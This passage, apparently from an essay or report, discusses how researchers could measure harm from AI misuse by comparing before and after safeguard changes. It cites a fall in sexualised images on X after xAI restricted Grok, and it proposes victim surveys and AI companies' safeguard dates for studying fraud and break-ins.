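Comparing harm between people with and without access to capable AI models gets harder every year, because the best models now write most major languages well and almost anyone can use them. Researchers can also compare harm before and after a sudden change in what a model will do. Sexualised images on X fell sharply after xAI restricted Grok's account there, which is good evidence that the tool caused many of them, though it doesn't show how many users went elsewhere.

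For fraud and break-ins, researchers would need records from before and after such a change, compiled using the same counting method throughout. A yearly survey asking a random sample of people and businesses what they lost, whether or not they told the police, would remove the effect of changes in reporting. AI companies could supply the dates when they tightened safeguards or banned large groups of accounts, so that researchers could check whether losses fell afterwards. Few people outside the AI companies and banks can see both these dates and the banks' records, which cover many of the losses.
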